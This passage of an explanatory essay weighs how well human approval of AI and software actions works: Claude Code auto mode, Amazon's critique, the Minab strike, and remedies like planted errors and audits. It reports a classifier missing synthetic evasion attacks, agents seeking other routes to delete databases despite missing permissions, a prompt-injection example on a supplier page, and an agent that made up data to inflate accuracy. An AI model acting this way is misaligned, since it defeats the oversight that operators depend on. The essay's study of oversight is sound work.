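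Among the flagged sessions described earlier, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. "Serious" meant a score of at least 7 on the grading model's scale of 0 to 10, where a 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level that Anthropic tested. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data.

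This is encouraging for declared delegation, but Anthropic didn't assign the modes at random. People doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves, which alone could make manual approval look worse. The grader may also have made mistakes that favoured one mode. Anthropic was also promoting the product it was studying, reporting that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

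The flagging could create this gap even if both modes caused serious harm equally often. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 with serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% would contain serious harm. If they flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because longer runs set off more false alarms, only 2.4% would. These totals are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones, but the example shows that the percentages can't establish how often either mode causes harm. The earlier experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the automatic check did far better, is better evidence on this point because it tested both checks on the same dangerous commands.

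An automatic check also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks it had designed to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when a change to important live systems could do a lot of damage.

A supplier can announce a delegation without the people responsible for the work taking it in. Anthropic announced the change, but a programmer may dismiss the notice without reading it, and the programmer's employer may never see it. Business customers on the enterprise plan were an exception, because they had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to consider the change.

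### Amazon's criticism of human approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, holds a similar view of repeated approvals. In June 2026 he told The Register that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". The Next Web reported his argument in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. Brandwine compared people who approve AI actions to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day, respond less reliably after weeks of false alarms, and eventually miss a real emergency. He said reviewers of AI agents do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

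Brandwine proposed keeping a person accountable without making that person approve every step. Each AI agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted on a person's behalf, rather than that the person acted. If the agent causes an outage, whoever deployed it is still responsible. The hospital could correct its misleading log in the same way. Entries such as "ordered by the purchasing system, deployed by the purchasing manager" would direct an investigator to the person who could change the workload.

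Amazon also gives each agent a maximum set of permissions, forbids some destructive actions, and narrows the permissions for each task. These limits are not foolproof. Brandwine described agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, become fixed on deleting it and starting again. Telling such an agent that it lacks permission doesn't help much, because it looks for another way to delete the database. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service works far better. A hospital that thinks it has delegated only drafting would have little reason to write such an explanation, since the clerk is supposed to know what not to disrupt.

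Brandwine cites experience but no published measurements, and Amazon sells the kind of automated services that this approach makes easier to use. After a series of outages that an internal briefing linked to AI-assisted changes, Amazon also turned to human approval, requiring a senior engineer to sign off on such changes by junior and mid-level staff, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* quotes an account that traces the trouble to advice an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

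The two policies can be compatible, because a senior engineer reading a finished change is in a much better position to judge what they are approving than a user answering their fiftieth permission prompt. They will become less compatible if AI tools keep producing more changes while the number of senior engineers stays the same.

### "A human makes the final decision"

Much more depends on a human decision when the deliverable is a list of targets. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), an article in Newsweek, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day with help from the Maven Smart System. Maven, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and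 recommends targets. It also runs Claude, although press accounts differ on how much Claude contributes to choosing targets.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the use of Claude in the war had followed the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision". He also said he didn't know exactly how the military had used it. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) finds these statements hard to reconcile. They are compatible if Amodei was relying on the military's rules, which could require a person to approve every strike whatever the software did. But someone who knows only those rules can't tell whether the approval was effective.

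Nobody has reported that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). If so, that person had the authority to refuse but may not have had the facts needed to do so. According to a Bloomberg investigation described in Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026), walls had separated the school from a neighbouring military base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed playground markings, but US databases still listed the whole site as military. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

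Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven. Some had expected it to flag old records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, these staff thought the software was checking the data, while Palantir thought that was the government's job. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies. The case is the best evidence here that people can skip one check because they wrongly believe another is in place, although in this case they believed the software was doing the checking.

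Other accounts give AI a smaller role. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts who compiled the target lists. A computer comparison of old and new images might have prevented the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency". These sources mostly agree that people had left a false entry in the database, but disagree about why nobody corrected it in time. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by November 26.

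The pace of the campaign is weak evidence of how carefully people reviewed each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people would have shared the work. Albergotti's sources thought the Minab site had probably been on a list for years, with lawyers reviewing it, and that reviewers would have checked it again in the day or two before the strike. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time available for such reviews is "exceedingly small". No published figure shows how long anyone spent on this site, or how many wrongly listed sites the reviewers removed. So it would be premature to call the approval a rubber stamp, especially since an attentive reviewer who saw only the outdated record might also have approved the strike.

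Other safeguards were weak. US Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the school before the attack. No one has shown that the military cut these teams because it trusted the final human decision. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) adds that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public explanation after grave harm to civilians.

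The UN mission asked whether the United States had done everything feasible to verify that the building was a military target, a more demanding test than whether a person had decided. It concluded that the United States had not, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Amnesty International USA objects that Amodei shifted the blame to an unnamed "human". The public knew who the operators were in Elish's cases, but in Minab a company can point to a human decision-maker whom nobody outside the military can identify or question.

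### What even weak approval preserves

A weak approval still gives an investigator somewhere to start. One expert quoted by Fortune (2026) says the laws of war require a person to be accountable "no matter what level of automation" an army uses. The same applies outside war. The Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2023) points out that someone harmed by a computer's decision can't argue with the computer and may not know whom to petition. Patients who thought Cigna had wrongly denied their claims could at least ask what the doctor who signed had looked at.

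But most of this doesn't depend on approving each item. Amazon's logs list a responsible person who doesn't have to click anything, and the hospital could do the same for its purchasing manager. Without the clerk, it would lose the chance that someone notices a strange order before it goes out.

That chance may be small. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check had missed. Adding their approval to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the researchers had chosen recognisably dangerous commands, the kind of fault a classifier looks for. A clerk might know from the morning news that a supplier's factory had burned down, which no spending limit or size alarm would catch. It would be reasonable to keep the clerk for such cases, provided the hospital didn't rely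 on the clerk to catch them.

Declaring a delegation could also make removing people from review seem normal. A hospital that announces in January that nobody reads glove orders may find it easier to say the same about drug orders in June, before it has safeguards suited to drugs. Within three months of changing the default in Claude Code, Anthropic was preparing to make the same change in most of its Claude apps.

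Hidden delegation can also spread without anyone announcing it. While manual approval was still the default in Claude Code, the share of users with a rule that let some commands run without asking grew by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each of those users had decided alone that a prompt wasn't worth reading, and no administrator had to review the decision.

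## Ways to keep review real or replace it

A hospital that relies on its clerk's approvals needs to know how many faulty orders the clerk stops, which the approval log doesn't show. The most direct way to find out is to put some faulty orders in the queue on purpose.

### Planted errors

Someone other than the clerk writes orders with known faults, such as an extra zero or an adult's dose for a child, and mixes them with the real ones. The hospital then counts how many of these planted orders the clerk rejects. The software holds back any the clerk approves, so none reaches a supplier.

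Suppose the clerk rejects 3 of 20 planted orders. The estimated catch rate is 3/20, or 15%, but luck plays a large part in such a small test. If the true catch rate is h, the chance of catching exactly k of the 20 is

C(20, k) × h^k × (1 − h)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k orders out of 20. A clerk with a true catch rate of 37.9% would catch three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 3.2% would catch three or more only 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 3% to 38%. That rules out a clerk who catches 80% of faults, but it can't separate a weak check from a nearly worthless one. If the clerk caught 30 of 200, the interval would shrink to roughly 10% to 21%. At 20 planted orders a month, that would take ten months.

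The test needs sound orders too, because a clerk who rejects everything would score 100%. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test of checks that stopped 64 of 65 defects planted in scientific code. The test also included 69 changes with no planted defect, which were harder to score because most of the objections to them pointed to real weaknesses. Likewise, a clerk who rejects an order that the hospital believed was sound may be right.

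The choice of faults also matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The hospital equivalent would be a ward order that the software failed to draft. The clerk would have nothing to reject, and a test made up only of wrong quantities would not reveal the problem.

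Airports have long used planted faults to test baggage screeners. In *threat image projection*, a computer adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns at once whether a suspected threat was planted. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a rough ranking, in which 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. A score reliable enough to justify sending someone for retraining required between 159 and 324 images, depending on the period. The number rose over time because most screeners were getting close to full marks, which made them harder to tell apart.

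The scores predicted performance on real objects. The airport also ran about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the planted images, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would stop 90% of real threats.

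Part of the reason may be that some planted images look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one in six did, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. It estimates that without the badly aligned images, screeners at one airport would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, but a hospital could easily do worse by inventing faults that its software would never produce. It would be better to plant faults that the software has produced before.

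Planted errors might also make people more alert by making faults less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed extra targets into a search for rare letters. In one experiment, people found 76% of the real targets instead of 68%, with no detectable rise in false alarms. But when every planted target was a T, people got better at finding real Ts, not Os. By this evidence, planting wrong quantities would not help the clerk notice wrong doses.

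Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted targets are a better use of people's time than a second reader. In their laboratory version of cancer screening, planted targets raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, with no convincing evidence that people got better at telling targets from other shapes. They advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only about 14 first readers, but together the two studies suggest that planted errors are a more reliable way to measure inattention than to correct it.

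Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to run such tests on their own staff. A company would report the share of planted flaws that got past both its AI monitors and its human reviewers, and how often managers overrode planted bad proposals for major decisions. Outside testers have planted failures to test the monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They expect the proposed tests to overstate how well reviewers do, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

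### Random audits

A hospital can also pick real orders at random and have someone check them thoroughly. If a share p of the orders is faulty and the auditor catches a share h of the faults, the chance that n checks turn up at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p × h)^n

If 1% of orders are faulty, a perfect auditor needs to check 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty order. An auditor who catches 80% of faults would need to check 373, and one who catches only 15%, like the clerk in the planted test, would need to check 1,996.

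Auditing a sample of orders measures quality, but it doesn't stop most of the bad orders. The hospital's software drafts 1,200 orders a day, or 26,400 in a month of 22 working days. If 1% are faulty, that is 264 faulty orders, and an audit of 299 orders would find about three of them, even if it caught every fault in the sample. The other 261 or so would go out unless the clerk stopped them.

An audit can, however, estimate the catch rate, which the clerk's record lacks. Suppose the clerk has rejected two faulty orders out of 1,000, which makes the software look excellent. If a perfect auditor checks 299 of the 998 approved orders and finds five faults, all 998 probably contain about 17. The clerk has then caught two of about 19 faults, or roughly 11%.

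*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly proposes that AI companies sample AI-made work and record whether and how people reviewed it, which defects surfaced later, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If reviewed work was as faulty as unreviewed work, managers would have reason to suspect that the review was nominal, although people may also have chosen to review the riskiest work.

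Knowing the true error rate can also change how carefully a reviewer checks. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that compared drafts with company filings. When its instructions gave a tenth of the drafts' true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when they gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. People may react less sharply, but a manager who tells a clerk that only 0.2% of orders are faulty misleads the clerk in the same way.

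### Comprehension audits

An auditor can examine the reviewer's understanding as well as the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies whose AI systems do much of their research. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and study it. They would then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes.

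The meeting would resemble the oral examination for a doctorate. The team would explain, without using AI to answer, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. At least one person would have to be able to answer questions about each important aspect. Nobody would have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows.

If the team failed, the company would have to pause every release that depended on the work until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, a whole unit could lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would face no discipline, which is meant to prevent the scapegoating that Elish described.

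Researchers who study oversight of advanced AI have long worried that its output will be too difficult for people to judge. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of output could overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. In the 2,135 public AI-related software projects they examined, the amount of code from the median regular contributor rose by 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Yet people still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, the same share as before.

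These figures are consistent with people still reviewing but giving each line less attention. They are weaker evidence that volume will become a problem before difficulty does, because the study counted comments and didn't test understanding. Longer changes may also contain more routine code that needs no comment.

Nobody has yet piloted comprehension audits, and they would be expensive, since each one needs an expert who has studied the work. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits.

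A hospital manager could run a version that takes much less work by asking the clerk, without warning, why yesterday's saline order was for 60 bags. Asking the same question about a chemotherapy order would quickly expose a clerk who doesn't know what a normal dose is. Such questions would be less useful for detecting inattention, because a clerk who can explain any order may still not read most of them.

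### Limits on flow

If volume is the main problem, an institution can limit how much work reaches its reviewers. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the condition for real review as

V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of items, L is the time each one takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. The hospital's 1,200 daily orders take 60 hours to review at three minutes each, and the clerk has six hours a day.

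Hiring more reviewers raises C, but Naito shows that this delays overload only briefly if the load keeps growing by a fixed percentage. At 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Slowing the growth is more effective. An institution with twice the capacity it needs would be overloaded after 2.6 years at 30% growth, but after 5.0 years at 15%.

Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review at institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. A computer scores each submission on things it can count, such as pages, patent claims and references. When the total score reaches the reviewers' capacity, further submissions wait. Nobody has to judge content to apply the limit, so it doesn't use up the review time it is meant to protect. In Naito's simulations, this postpones overload by a median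 of three years compared with improving supervision alone. The simulations use assumed growth rates, though, and in most of them the advantage disappears if the limit's effect on the load fades within about six years.

The website arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has adopted a simpler limit. Naito reports that in 2026 it began allowing each person only two submissions a month.

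A per-person limit on submissions doesn't cap the total, because the number of people submitting can grow. It also doesn't account for how long each submission takes to review. One patent application might have three claims and ten pages, while another has fifty claims and 120 pages, which is why Naito's score is based on more than the number of submissions.

Some work can't wait in a queue for human review. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that sets off 5,000 alerts at an AI company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years, and the agents that caused the alerts might still be running during that time.

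The hospital has an easier option because it controls its own orders. It could combine the wards' daily glove orders into one weekly order for the whole building. The clerk would have far fewer orders to read and the wards would get the same supplies, but a mistake in the combined order would be larger.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Mitchell and colleagues note that a reviewer who has already seen the machine's answer is more likely to agree with it, even with enough time. The hospital could therefore ask the clerk to enter a quantity before the screen shows the draft order. Researchers call designs like this *cognitive forcing*.

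Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. In one design, people decided before they saw the suggestion. In another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only on request. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were shown a suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

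The dislike matters because people work around steps that annoy them. Many users of Claude Code wrote broad rules to avoid its permission prompts, and a clerk could similarly type any number to make the draft appear. At 20 seconds each, 1,200 guesses would also take six hours and 40 minutes, longer than the clerk has for checking.

Closer involvement can also mean less finished work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals spent half an hour with an AI agent on a test that a software company had used in hiring. The task was to predict which employees would leave, using data that didn't record who had left. By default, the agent made up the missing information from the same data it then used for its predictions, so its high accuracy meant nothing. Of the 15 submissions that included a trained model, 11 had this flaw.

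In one study, people who delegated more completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. Those who were more involved understood the work better. The study was small and didn't assign people to work in different ways, so it can't prove that involvement caused these differences. A manager who counted finished work would still have preferred the people who delegated more.

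### Risk tiers

Careful review makes more sense for a few actions than for all of them. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping. It recommends letting agents read data freely, having one person approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If nobody responds in time, the system should normally block the action.

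Plans deserve the most attention, along with steps that are hard to undo. Claude Code's users already reject plans much more often than single commands. In the hospital, the clerk could study the monthly ordering plan and read every order for a dangerous drug or for goods the supplier won't take back. The software could send routine orders by itself, within a spending limit.

The software may put an order in the wrong tier. Suppose the hospital places 100 orders a month for dangerous drugs and 900 for other goods. One drug order in 100 is faulty, each uncaught fault costs $50,000, and a three-minute check costs $1.50 and catches 80% of faults. If the software treats ten of the drug orders as routine, the hospital loses an extra $4,000 a month on average (0.1 × 0.8 × $50,000). If it sends 90 routine orders to the clerk by mistake, the extra checks cost $135. The hospital should therefore send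 doubtful orders to the clerk, as long as there aren't so many that the clerk starts skimming.

Someone may also try to get an order into the wrong tier. AWS advises against letting a language model choose the tier if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent. A supplier's web page could contain the words "routine item, no review needed", and the model might classify the order accordingly. Fixed rules about the product, quantity and price are harder to manipulate.

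AWS allows standing approvals for routine work if they are narrow. "Approve up to 500 boxes of gloves from this supplier until March" would qualify, but "approve all glove orders" would remove people from a whole class of decisions. AWS gives no figures for how often risk classifiers make mistakes, so the hospital would have to measure this by auditing a random sample of the orders its software classed as routine.

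### What real review costs

All these remedies put back some of the labour that the hospital bought the software to save. AI companies face the same tension. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Removing all of that waiting could make the sessions up to five times faster, so the time lost to human review is easier to see than the harm that review prevents.

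In 2025, OpenAI said that the best models could complete the professional tasks in GDPval, its test of AI systems, about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5, a model from that year, to 3.6 times. A faster model can't raise that limit unless people also spend less time reviewing.

A more accurate system doesn't necessarily mean that fewer faults get through, either. In Lijo's model, someone who checks for exactly as long as is worthwhile lets through the same share of faults as the system improves, until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Until then, the only benefit is saved time. Making faults easier to find does let fewer through. For example, the hospital could show the stock count beside each order so that the clerk doesn't have to look it up.

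To decide which orders are worth checking, the hospital can turn the earlier rule for when checking pays into a break-even cost:

break-even cost of a fault = cost of the check / (fault rate × catch rate)

The check is worth doing if a fault would cost more than this. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 orders a month, again with a check that costs $1.50 and catches 80% of faults.

| Type of order | Orders a month | Faulty | Break-even cost of a fault | Likely cost of a fault | Sensible choice |
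|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drugs | 100 | 1% | $187.50 | $50,000 | Full review |
| Surgical instruments | 300 | 0.5% | $375 | $400 | Sampled review |
| Gloves and saline | 600 | 0.2% | $937.50 | $100 | Declared delegation |

For the drugs, full review costs $150 a month and prevents an average of $40,000 in losses. The $40,000 figure assumes that the clerk catches 80% of the faults, so the hospital should plant some to test that rate. A glance that caught 10% would prevent only $5,000.

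Checking all 300 instrument orders costs $450 and prevents $480 in losses, so full review would lose money if the fault rate were slightly lower than estimated. The hospital could instead check a random 30 a month for $45. This would stop few faults, but over time it would show whether full review was worth paying for.

For gloves and saline, full review costs $900 and prevents $96 in losses. The hospital should say openly that the software decides these orders, and add a spending limit and an alarm for unusual quantities. Auditing 30 of these orders a month would also make sense, but reaching 373 checks would take more than a year, so the hospital would have to rely on the alarm to catch a sudden change.

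With these choices, people carefully read 160 orders a month instead of 1,000, which takes eight hours instead of 50. Drug orders take five of the eight hours. If the hospital can't spare those five hours, it shouldn't let the software draft drug orders, because a lethal dose may cost no more than a safe one and so pass every spending limit.
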